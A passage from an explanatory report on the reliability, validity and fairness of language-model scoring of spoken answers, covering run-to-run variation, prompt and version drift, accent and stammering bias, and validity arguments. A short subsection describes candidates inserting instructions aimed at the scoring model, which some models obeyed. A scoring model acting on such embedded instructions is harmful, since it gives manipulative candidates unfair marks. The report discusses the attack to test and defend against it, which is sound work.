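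The agreement may be somewhat weaker in practice than it looks, for two reasons. Hasan and colleagues chose the judge using the same 102 conversations on which they reported its accuracy. They also rescaled each human rater's scores separately before the comparison, which removes much of the difference between generous and severe raters that an intraclass correlation would normally reflect.

The result on Empathize is surprising because the model could not hear tone of voice or silences. Hasan and colleagues conclude that transcripts contain substantial information about these skills. That is fair, but it does not show that tone is unimportant. Clinicians who choose kind words probably tend to say them kindly, so the words can predict ratings of both wording and tone. A transcript-based judge would overrate a student who recited the right phrases in a bored voice.

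All ten judges did worst on Be Explicit, with correlations from 0.414 to 0.598, and Hasan and colleagues do not know why. Part of the reason may be that participants differed less on this skill. In the earlier trial, its scores had standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.11, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for Empathize. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 did much better than GPT-5.4 on the same conversations. The judges may also have given too much credit for softened bad news. In Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, models sometimes softened their own replies in a similar way, even when accuracy was the goal. Comparing the judges' scores for blunt and softened versions of the same news would test this explanation.

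Hasan and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 in a new study of 59 clinicians and students, who each had two conversations with an AI patient and received feedback. The average score rose from 0.403 to 0.471. Empower and Empathize improved, while Be Explicit hardly changed. The study had no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that practice with the software or an easier second scenario could explain the rise.

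No human rated these new conversations. The participants chose from 24 scenarios, in fields from dentistry to newborn care. The judge's accuracy figures all come from conversations with human actors about advanced cancer, so the correlation of 0.759 may not apply to the new scores.

### When most candidates are polite

People usually behave well in interviews and examinations, which makes politeness look easy to score. Suppose that human raters give 90 of 100 candidates a 4 for politeness and the other 10 a 2. A program that gives everybody a 4 would produce these results, compared with a sample that is half polite and half impolite:

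| Sample | Exact agreement | Average error | Impolite candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 polite, 10 impolite | 90% | 0.2 points | 0 of 10 |
| 50 polite, 50 impolite | 50% | 1.0 points | 0 of 50 |

The program is equally useless in both samples, but it could appear accurate in the first. This is a reason for caution about the mock interviews, where managers gave politeness their highest average score and GPT-4 Turbo's average was almost identical.

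Correlation, like quadratic weighted kappa, has the opposite problem because it falls when candidates are more alike. A correlation of 0.80 in a varied group would drop to about 0.55 in a group with half the spread, even if the scorer's errors stayed the same size. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) shows how low the correlation may fall. It compared an audio model's ratings of AI voice agents with human ratings of 209 sessions. On most of the eight criteria, the large majority of sessions had an average human rating of at least 4. Among those sessions, the correlations between the model's ratings and the human ratings ranged from −0.03 to 0.23.

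A proper test needs plenty of impolite answers, including some that are impolite only in tone. One way to get them is to record the same sentences in different voices. An actor playing the phone-shop candidate could say these lines to an angry customer:

| Words | Voice | Likely human rating | Score from a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry about the delay. Could I call the factory for you?" | Warm | High | High |
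| The same | Irritated | Low | High |
| "It's not my fault. I'll call the factory." | Warm | Middling | Low |
| The same | Irritated | Low | Low |

The ratings here are guesses, but any scorer that receives only the words must give both voices the same score. The sample should also include the same lines addressed to a friend, a customer and a manager. It should have some excessively polite answers too, since a nurse who hedges an urgent warning has chosen the wrong tone. Several raters who know the relevant workplace should listen to every recording. Acted rudeness may be unusually obvious, so the sample also needs real answers that listeners found impolite.

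A second sample should have the normal proportion of impolite candidates, to show how often the scorer would wrongly flag polite ones. As with off-topic answers, even a low false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones when impolite candidates are rare.

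## Whether scores stay stable when nothing relevant has changed

If a candidate submits the same recording twice, it should get the same score both times. With a language model, the score may change for several reasons:

- The model picks its output partly at random, so running it again can change the score.
- Somebody rewords the prompt without changing the rubric.
- The provider replaces the model with a new version.
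- Speech recognition software produces a different transcript of the same audio.

The choice of task also matters. A person will give different answers to two questions about difficult customers, but their score for communication skills should not depend much on which question they were asked.

### Scoring the same answer again

A language model's randomness depends mainly on a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable next word, so it should give the same response the same score every time. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, tested this at ETS with two models. A fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent, but GPT-4 was not. They do not report how much GPT-4's scores varied. Fine-tuning may not explain Llama's consistency,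 because the models differed in other ways too.

Open-ended answers seem harder to score consistently than answers to structured questions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 60 essays six times at temperature zero. Its rankings of the essays correlated at about 0.85 between runs, while its marks for structured questions barely changed.

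Some newer models do not allow a temperature of zero. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), researchers had OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 students five times. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, gave only 13% the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points.

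Reliability can be high even when scores often change slightly between runs. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each scored 996 short answers three times, from 0 to 4. The GPT model had a single-run reliability of 0.94, but two runs gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time. The average difference was about a quarter of a point, which matters little for practice but could matter near a pass mark.

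In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam papers four times. Its average mark stayed between 15.1 and 15.2 out of 40, but 23 candidates (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others.

### How a generalisability study divides the variation

A generalisability study estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the scores. Suppose a model scores three candidates using two prompts that express the same rubric in different words:

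| Candidate | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Chen | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **4** | **3.5** |

Prompt 2 is one point more generous on average. If the prompts differed in no other way, everyone would gain a point, but Ben gains two and Chen gains none. The prompts therefore also disagree about who is better. A standard calculation, analysis of variance, divides the variation like this:

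| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Consistent differences between candidates | 0.50 |
| Difference in generosity between prompts | 0.33 |
| Prompts ranking candidates differently | 0.50 |

(With only one run per prompt, the last figure also includes random variation.)

An employer who only wants to rank candidates can ignore the difference in generosity between the two prompts. The generalisability coefficient, which works like reliability, is then 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50 for one prompt. Averaging the two prompts halves the error and raises the coefficient to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25) = 0.67. With a fixed pass mark, the difference in generosity also counts as error, and the coefficient for one prompt drops to 0.50 / 1.33, or about 0.38.

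Kishore extends this to models and repeated runs, using simulated scores for 120 written requests. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at 0.93, which looks excellent. But the coefficient was only 0.74 when Kishore also counted the choice of model and prompt as sources of error. Extra runs were a poor way to raise it:

| Prompts | Models | Runs of each combination | Scores per answer | Generalisability coefficient |
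|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models. However, Sunkavalli found a similar pattern when 12 real models each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Random variation between runs made up 7.8% of the total variance, differences in severity between models made up 16.7%, and disagreements between models about particular essays made up 14.3%. Checking only repeated runs would have missed the last two sources, which accounted for about four-fifths of the unwanted variation.

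### Prompts, transcripts and tasks

Small changes to a prompt can affect scores about as much as randomness in the model's output does. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) had language models score 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in their second language. They changed one condition at a time and compared GPT-4o's new scores with its original ones. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.78 when they removed background information from the prompt and 0.75 when they asked for a comment before the score instead of after it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 gave 0.73 in one run and 0.79 in another. Llama 3 was more sensitive, with a kappa of 0.51 when it had to write the comment first, though 81% of its scores stayed within one point on a ten-point scale.

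Scoring more answers does not solve this problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that confidence intervals shrink with more data even if every score depends on the same arbitrary choice of prompt and model. The results therefore look more certain than they are.

The closest evidence on transcripts comes from mental health screening. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 111 people in Scotland describing their daily lives during lockdown. Three fairly small language models estimated each person's scores on an anxiety and depression questionnaire from a human transcript and from transcripts by three sizes of Whisper. Each model scored each transcript three times.

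Phi-4 and Gemma 2 were consistent on every transcript, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.89 between runs. Llama 3.1 was much less consistent. Its correlation for anxiety fell from 0.75 with human transcripts to 0.36 with transcripts from the smallest Whisper model, and its correlation for depression fell from 0.82 to 0.38. The Whisper transcripts contained only about ten errors per 100 words. A company should therefore test consistency on the automatic transcripts it will use.

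The choice of transcript also affected the two consistent models. The rank correlations between their average scores from human transcripts and from Whisper transcripts were only 0.75 to 0.87. With only random variation between runs, they should have been about 0.96. Fluency scores could easily be affected in the same way, since speech recognisers differ in how many hesitations they leave out.

Changing the task can change scores even more. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two trained human raters and seven language models score four pieces of writing by each of 30 learners of Chinese. The table shows the reliability of one score from one rater, first for a particular task and then for any task of the same type.

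| Raters and type of task | Particular task | Any task of that type |
|---|---|---|
| People, stories | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Models, stories | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| People, emails | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Models, emails | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Part of the drop reflects real differences in how well people perform on different tasks, rather than scoring error. Setting more tasks helps. With two tasks of each type and two raters, reliability rose to 0.81 for human scoring and 0.71 for model scoring. Thirty learners are too few for precise estimates, but an employer who asks a single interview question should still not expect a dependable score, even if the model scores the answer many times.

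### New versions and trend scoring

A new version of a model can be much stricter or more generous than the old one. Sunkavalli measured the change for five pairs of models that scored the same Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000:

| Old model | New model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
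| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its average score would have dropped by 133 points, even though its pupils wrote no worse. Schools can't always keep using the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, and Casabianca and colleagues warn that providers retire versions on their own schedule.

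Testing companies can detect drift in an automated scorer with trend scoring, in which they rescore a fixed set of answers at intervals. A fall in the average for the fixed set must come from the scorer, whereas a fall in the average for new candidates could also come from the candidates. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

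A company should store both the recordings and their original transcripts. If rescoring the recordings changes the scores but rescoring the original transcripts does not, the speech recogniser is the likely cause.

The choice of answers to rescore can make trend scoring misleading. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) illustrates this with scores of 1 and 2. Suppose a new scorer gives half of all answers a 1 and half a 2, regardless of their original scores. The new average is 1.5. If 90 of the 100 answers originally scored 2, the old average was 1.9, so the new scorer looks stricter. If 80 of them originally scored 1, the old average was 1.2, and the same scorer looks more generous. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that the rate of exact agreement can mislead in a similar way.

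Donoghue and Sgammato's solution requires two original scores for each answer in a sample. Among answers whose first original score was 2, for example, the company compares the new scores with the second original scores. Both sets should move towards the average by the same amount, so any difference between them comes from the new scorer.

When a company finds a shift, it can adjust the new scores using answers that people have scored. In Sunkavalli's study, subtracting each model's average error on 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. This corrected the models' overall severity but not the other differences between their scores and people's scores on particular essays.

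### Agreement between models

Two language models can agree closely and both be wrong, because similar training may give them similar biases. Suppose real differences in speaking skill have a variance of 1, a shared bias unrelated to skill adds a variance of 1 to both models' scores, and random error adds 0.1 to each. The models' scores would correlate at 0.95 with each other (2.0/2.1) but at 0.69 with real skill (1/√2.1). Adding a third model with the same bias would not reveal the problem.

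Wang and colleagues found signs of this in their study of graduate writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 almost always agreed with each other more than with the human experts, often by a wide margin. Unreliable human scores probably don't fully explain the gap, since the experts also usually agreed with each other more than with the models. On the use of connecting words, the models' scores were consistently more than one point from the experts' average. A company that checked one of these models against another could have mistaken this shared error for accuracy.

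The mental health study found a similar pattern for speech. Phi-4's and Gemma 2's anxiety estimates from human transcripts had a rank correlation of 0.87 with each other, but only about 0.47 with the speakers' own questionnaire answers. The gap between these correlations is probably wider than it would be for fluency, because a recording of a minute or two may contain little evidence of anxiety.

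A model can agree closely with itself and still disagree with human raters. In the study of physics marking, DeepSeek's essay rankings correlated with the human ranking at only about 0.1, although its own runs correlated with each other at 0.85. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with kappas of 0.89 to 0.97 between repeated scores from the same model and 0.56 to 0.75 between models and human raters. Averaging repeated runs would make such scores more stable, but not much more accurate.

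### Padding, spelling and off-topic answers

A consistent scorer may still respond to irrelevant features of an answer. Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested this in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* by altering answers and rescoring them. They used 545 written answers from a test in which students explain how they would handle situations such as a disagreement between teammates. GPT-5 models identified relevant features in each answer, and a regression combined them into a score from 1 to 5. The test measures personal and professional skills, so spelling and sophisticated writing should not affect the score.

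The last column shows Cohen's *d*, the change in the average score relative to the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Change to the answer | Average score | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a sentence restating the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
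| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Alter 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Alter 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewrite in very simple English | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewrite in more complex English | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Pair with another question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Pair with a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

These results are mostly encouraging. Repeating an answer lowered the score. By contrast, Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier system, also built on a neural language model, that scored repeated answers almost a full point higher on a six-point scale. Spelling mistakes hardly affected the score until the text became almost unreadable.

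The result for the stock sentence is more worrying for a politeness score. Adding this sentence raised the average by 0.17 points, even though it contained only a promise of a respectful, non-judgmental approach and no description of one. The spread of scores also narrowed, which suggests that weaker answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence, so a candidate who memorised several might gain more.

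Style also mattered slightly more than the separate effect sizes suggest. The simplest and most complex versions scored 0.33 points apart, although the simplest were also shorter and may have lost some content. Off-topic answers lost many points, but 65% of those paired with a question about a different skill still scored above the minimum, so a separate off-topic detector would be useful.

Walsh and Ivan, who both work for the company that runs the test, studied one scoring system using written answers. Their results may not apply to speech, because random spelling mistakes usually produce non-words that a model can recognise as errors, while a speech recogniser often substitutes a real word with a different meaning. Someone could repeat the experiment with spoken answers, adding recognition errors, repeated passages and stock phrases.

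### Answers that address the scorer

A language model receives the candidate's words in the same prompt as its scoring instructions, so it may treat part of an answer as a new instruction. A candidate could exploit this by giving the scorer instructions instead of answering the question. Casabianca and colleagues tried this on several models, and it worked on some of them. They suggest fine-tuning the model on such answers with a score of 0, then testing whether it scores new ones correctly.

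A test provider should have to show that its own system catches these manipulative answers, and report both the share it catches and the share of honest answers it wrongly flags. Testers should speak the answers aloud, because speech recognition may change the wording. In a live interview with an artificial interviewer, honest candidates also talk to the software, for example to ask it to repeat a question. A rule that flagged every remark to the software would flag these requests too, so a person needs to review flagged answers, as with off-topic ones. The provider should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because either change could make a trick work that failed before.

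## Fairness across accents, first languages and speech conditions

Suppose two learners both describe a picture by saying, "The girl is sleeping, so her brother turns off the light." The speech recogniser transcribes one learner correctly. The other has a stronger accent, and the transcript reads, "The gail is leaping, so her brother turns off the light." *CARB* (Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues, 2026) describes the start of that transcript as a real recognition error from an educational app.

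Only two of the eleven words are wrong, but they affect the scores for several criteria. Relevance drops because the answer no longer mentions a girl or anyone asleep. Coherence drops because "so" now joins two unrelated events. "Gail" also looks like a vocabulary mistake. Fluency hardly changes if the scorer measures only timing. A listener who understood the accent would have given both learners the same marks for content.

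A scoring model or a recogniser given the question might infer the words a speaker intended, but this can also hide real mistakes. When Al-Ali and colleagues gave recognisers the question as context, the overall error rate fell, but the recognisers also replaced more wrong answers with the expected ones. A learner who said "spices" instead of "species" could therefore get credit for the correct word.

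### Recognition errors by accent and dialect

The standard measure of speech recognition accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words per 100 words spoken. *TRIDENT* (2025) summarises a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers and found average rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Newer recognisers make fewer errors, but large gaps between groups of speakers remain. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers, two of which appear in the table. The Black and white speakers all lived in the United States and read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the gap between the two groups.

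| Speakers | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indian accent | 19.0% | 7.8% |
| Black or African American | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| White | 9.4% | 2.8% |

Qwen3-ASR is more accurate for both Black and white speakers, but the accuracy gap between the two groups is much wider. Which recogniser is fairer depends on how an employer uses the scores. If candidates have to reach a fixed pass mark, a Black candidate benefits from fewer errors even though white candidates' transcripts improve more. If candidates compete for a single job, that larger improvement could leave a Black candidate worse off.

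About half of Whisper's errors on Indian accents were extra words. In one case, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". In another, the transcript repeated "the 1st day of" over and over. A scorer could easily treat such a transcript as off topic or incoherent.

Qwen3-ASR and four of the other recognisers pass the audio to a language model pretrained on text. Ginjala and colleagues expected this to increase bias, since most of that text is standard English, but they found no general increase in the racial gap. This is useful evidence about how speech language models transcribe, but it does not show whether they score accented speakers fairly.

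Background noise can widen the gaps between accents. With moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. Tests taken in a quiet test centre may therefore be fairer across accents than tests taken at home.

Newer speech recognisers will not necessarily close the gaps in error rates between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers of English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps larger than a typical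 speaker would experience, but they still matter for test takers with those accents.

Developers often don't check how well these systems handle different accents. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports, and only 12 used recordings chosen to include a variety of accents.

Broad labels such as "African accent" can hide differences between regional accents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports average error rates as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but above 25% in many systems for West and North African accents. Dialects and creoles can be even harder to transcribe. *TRIDENT* cites research on Jamaican Patois in which a large Whisper model had an error rate of 89%. A smaller version fine-tuned on Patois recordings had an error rate of 30%, which suggests that much of the problem is a lack of suitable training data.

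A high error rate could also mean that a speaker's pronunciation is hard for anyone to understand, in which case a lower score might be justified. Al-Ali and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They had people from 54 countries read the same short answers, and found that error rates were roughly twice as high for speakers with heavy accents as for native speakers. Three English tutors then judged 402 recordings by two of the speakers. Whisper made errors in about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors accepted.

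The evidence is too weak to support Al-Ali and colleagues' conclusion that accent alone explains the higher error rate. It relies on only two speakers, and more than half of the answers in the test set were single words, which recognisers often get wrong for everybody. On single words, even the best of the eight recognisers had an error rate of 34% across all speakers. The 40% figure does show that a recognition error is poor evidence of bad pronunciation, especially in a short answer.

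### Group differences and scoring bias

Scoring bias means that people with the same ability get different scores because of their group. Different average scores between first-language groups do not prove bias, because the groups differ in how much English their members have studied, and people who have studied English longer usually speak it better.

Suppose 1,000 people take a speaking test with scores from 0 to 5. Three quarters have first language A and one quarter have first language B. The human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

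| | Language A | Language B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 3.40 | 2.90 | 3.28 |
| Average machine score | 3.48 | 2.66 | 3.28 |
| Machine minus human | +0.08 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Standardised difference | +0.10 | −0.30 | 0 |

The last row divides each difference by 0.8. For language B, the calculation is:

> (2.66 − 2.90) / 0.8 = −0.30

The machine looks perfectly calibrated overall because its scores are too high for the larger group and too low for the smaller one, and these errors cancel out. For language B, the difference between machine and human scores is twice the usual limit of 0.15. The two groups are 0.50 points apart in the human scores and 0.82 points apart in the machine scores, so the machine widens the gap by 0.32 points.

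A standardised difference can have causes other than accent. A scorer that avoids extreme scores will overrate a weak group and underrate a strong one, even if it receives no information about how anyone sounds. Comparing people with similar human scores helps separate this effect from bias against a group.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a group's average difference, so a testing company should also report the typical size of the errors for each group. Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa are less suitable for comparing groups because they also depend on the range of ability in each group.

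Differential item functioning is a difference in scores between groups on one question among people of equal ability. Suppose speakers of language A and speakers of language B both average 3.0 on the rest of the test, but on a question about their home town the A speakers average 3.1 and the B speakers 2.7. The recogniser may be getting place names wrong in the B speakers' answers. The question could also be harder for them for a legitimate reason, so somebody has to examine the recordings and transcripts.

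This method depends on a fair measure of ability. If the same recogniser lowers language B speakers' scores on every question, matching people by their total machine score hides the problem. A speaker of language B would be matched with a less able speaker of language A, and no single question would stand out. Matching on human scores is better if those scores are fair.

Human raters' scores may not be a fair standard for testing a program. The raters Winke and colleagues studied were more lenient towards people whose first language they had learned. Judged against their scores, a program without that bias would look too severe towards the favoured group, and a program that had learned the bias would look fair.

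### Bias in the scoring model

Even when the transcript is correct, a score can be unfair, because the scoring model may be influenced by signs of the speaker's background in the words or the sound. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) looks for this influence inside two graders, one that uses transcripts and one that also uses audio. The main data came from BULATS, a Cambridge test of business English. Human examiners had given Dutch speakers an average of 4.46 out of 6, compared with 3.64 for everyone else. Gujarati speakers averaged 3.31, compared with 3.76 for everyone else.

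A neural grader turns each answer into a list of numbers before it calculates a score. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find the direction in these numbers that best separates Dutch speakers from others. They calculated how moving an answer in that direction would change its score. A result below 1 means the score tends to rise, above 1 means it tends to fall, and 1 means no effect. The table shows the results measured near each grader's output.

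| Direction | Transcript grader | Audio grader |
|---|---|---|
| At least level A2 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Dutch speaker | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Gujarati speaker | 1.10 | 1.04 |

In the transcript grader, the Dutch direction raised the score almost as clearly as reaching level A2 did. This could be a bias, or the Dutch speakers in the data may have spoken better English. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it takes the examiners' scores as the standard without testing them for bias.

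Labroo and colleagues conclude that the audio grader contained a lot of information about first languages but was largely insensitive to it. The table only weakly supports this. The Dutch result of 0.89 is close to 1, but so is the result for reaching level A2, which should have a large effect on the score, so the method may produce weaker results for this grader. Neither grader is a speech language model that follows a written rubric, so those models still need their own tests.

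Evidence on large language models comes mainly from writing. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 essays and used it to score 12,100 TOEFL essays by writers with 11 different first languages. Within each of the three proficiency bands ETS had already assigned, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones.

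The result is worrying, but three bands match people by ability only coarsely. If European writers tended to be near the top of each band and East Asian writers near the bottom, an unbiased scorer would produce the same pattern. Comparing essays with the same detailed human score would be a stronger test, though any bias among the human raters would still affect it.

Dialect can also influence a language model's judgment of a person. A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, cited in the American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) against two companies, found that dialect prejudice predicted AI decisions about people's character and employability. Those decisions were not speaking scores, but a scored job interview leads to a similar decision.

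Telling the model to ignore a candidate's dialect may not make its scoring fair. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the style of written answers while keeping their content the same, and found that instructions to ignore style did not prevent bias. Developers could run a similar test on speech with the CARB recordings, in which dozens of people read the same answers. Since the words are identical, any consistent difference in relevance or coherence scores between accents would suggest bias in the recogniser or the scorer.

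*Fairness in the Age of Automation*, a doctoral dissertation by Muñoz Sánchez at the University of Gothenburg (defence date 6 November 2026), also concerns writing, not speech. It studies systems that assign Council of Europe levels to learners' essays, mostly in Swedish, with some in English and French. Two of its five articles test whether names in an essay affect the assigned level, which could reveal ethnic or gender bias. The dissertation concludes that the systems seem to rely on features of learner language instead of irrelevant details, but are far too inaccurate for high-stakes use. The first finding does not carry over to speech, because essays contain no accents or speech recognition errors.

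### An audit with 20 speakers per group

Uehara checked a speech scorer separately for each first language, but tested only the timing features, not their combination with a language model. Among the six groups with 18 to 20 speakers, the correlation with human fluency ratings ranged from 0.40 for speakers from Taiwan to 0.94 for speakers from Thailand. The other four groups had only four speakers each, too few for a stable estimate.

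The results are too imprecise to show that the scorer works well for Thai learners but badly for Taiwanese ones. The 95% confidence interval for Taiwan runs from −0.16 to 0.85. At the low end, the scorer would do worse than chance, and at the high end it would be more accurate than it was for the whole sample.

Chance alone can produce wide differences between groups this small. If the true correlation were 0.76 in every group, samples of 20 would usually give results between about 0.49 and 0.90. The results for Taiwan and Thailand fall slightly outside that range, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Even a real difference would not prove bias, because the Thai group may have included a wider range of ability, which raises correlation.

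A high correlation does not prove fairness either, because it would not reveal whether a scorer gave every Thai speaker one point too few. Uehara rightly does not claim that these results show fairness or unfairness.

Useful audits need far more people. Estimating a correlation of 0.76 to within about 0.05 takes roughly 280 speakers per group. Average differences also need large samples. If the gaps between machine and human scores in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average difference of −0.24 for language B would have a margin of error of about 0.07 with 250 speakers. With 20 speakers, the margin would be 0.26, so the audit could not rule out a difference of zero.

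### Deaf speakers and people who stammer

Recognition errors can be much more frequent for deaf speakers. The ACLU complaint cites a 2024 study in which several recognisers got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. At that rate, five or six of the eleven words about the sleeping girl would be wrong, leaving little accurate text to score.

In March 2025, the ACLU filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf, Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for promotion after a video interview on HireVue's platform. The complaint alleges that HireVue's technology was likely to transcribe her speech badly and lower her score, and that some of the spoken questions and instructions had no subtitles. A candidate who cannot fully understand a question may lose marks for relevance even if the speech recogniser transcribes every word of the answer correctly.

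According to the complaint, Intuit had seen a similar problem before. Its software measured how closely the complainant followed a script when she talked to customers. The software failed to recognise some of her words, so it wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. Customers nevertheless rated her highly.

Intuit denies these allegations, and HireVue says this hiring process used no AI-backed assessment, as Fisher Phillips reports in *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. Public Justice's page *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* lists no outcome. The allegations describe a plausible way that recognition errors could harm a deaf employee, but they do not establish that she was denied the promotion because of an automated score.

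A fluency scorer can penalise people who stammer even if the transcript is perfect. Stammering can involve repeated sounds, stretched sounds and blocks, in which the speaker knows the word but cannot get it out. A block may look just like a long pause for thought.

The simple three-feature scorer that gave the phone-shop answer 3.20 shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a candidate says the same 68 words but has three additional blocks of two seconds each. The answer now lasts 40 seconds instead of 34, which lowers the speed from 120 to 102 words a minute, and it has four long silences instead of one:

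> Score = 3.00 − 0.56 − 0.60 + 0.10 = 1.94

The score falls by more than a point, even though the candidate's English and story are the same. Extra time would not help, because the formula would still count the silences and the slower speech.

Blocks can also cause recognition errors. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the error rate of a small Whisper model rose more than fourfold for African accents and hardly changed for Canadian ones. The silences were artificial, but the result suggests that people with both a stammer and an unfamiliar accent could be at particular risk. Repetitions are also a difficulty. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research in which Whisper transcribed only 56% of disfluent words correctly, though that figure isn't specific to stammering.

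Whether pauses should count toward the score depends on what the test is meant to measure. A stammering block that a speaker would also have in their first language is weak evidence about their English, and in an interview for a shop job it is weak evidence about how they treat customers. An employer could leave fluency out of the score and have a person judge the content from the recording. A language test that has to report fluency could use a human rater who can distinguish stammering from searching for a word.

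## The validity evidence a scoring system needs before use

Suppose a program gives the phone-shop candidate 2 out of 5 for politeness, and the employer rejects everyone who scores below 3. The rejection could be a mistake even if trained raters would also have given a 2. The candidate may have done badly on this one question, or may be blunt in interviews but polite to customers. The employer therefore needs a validity argument, the reasoning and evidence that justify interpreting and using a score in a stated way.

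### From an answer to a rejection

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, describes validation as a task with two steps. The people responsible for a score first state every claim they rely on when they interpret or use it, and then check how plausible each claim is. Kane groups the claims into four inferences, which lead from what a person said to what somebody decides about them. For the rejected candidate, they look like this:

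| Inference | Claim | Evidence needed | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The answer deserves a 2 under the rubric | Agreement with several trained listeners, on impolite answers as well as polite ones | The model treats words the candidate quotes from the shop as rudeness to the interviewer |
| Generalisation | The candidate would average about 2 over many similar questions | Reliability across questions, prompts and repeated scoring | A question about an angry customer lowers some people's scores and not others' |
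| Extrapolation | The candidate would be impolite to real customers | Correlation with later ratings by customers or supervisors | Nervous candidates sound curt in interviews but not at work |
| Decision | The employer should reject people who score below 3 | Results for people on both sides of the pass mark, including different groups | Most people below 3 would have done the job well |

The claims form a chain, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for a failure in another. Close agreement with human raters supports only the claim in the first row.

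Generalisation can fail badly when an interview has only one scored question. Suppose politeness scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a single score has a reliability of 0.40, about what Song and colleagues found when language models scored one story. The best estimate of the candidate's long-run average is then:

> 3.5 + 0.40 × (2 − 3.5) = 2.9

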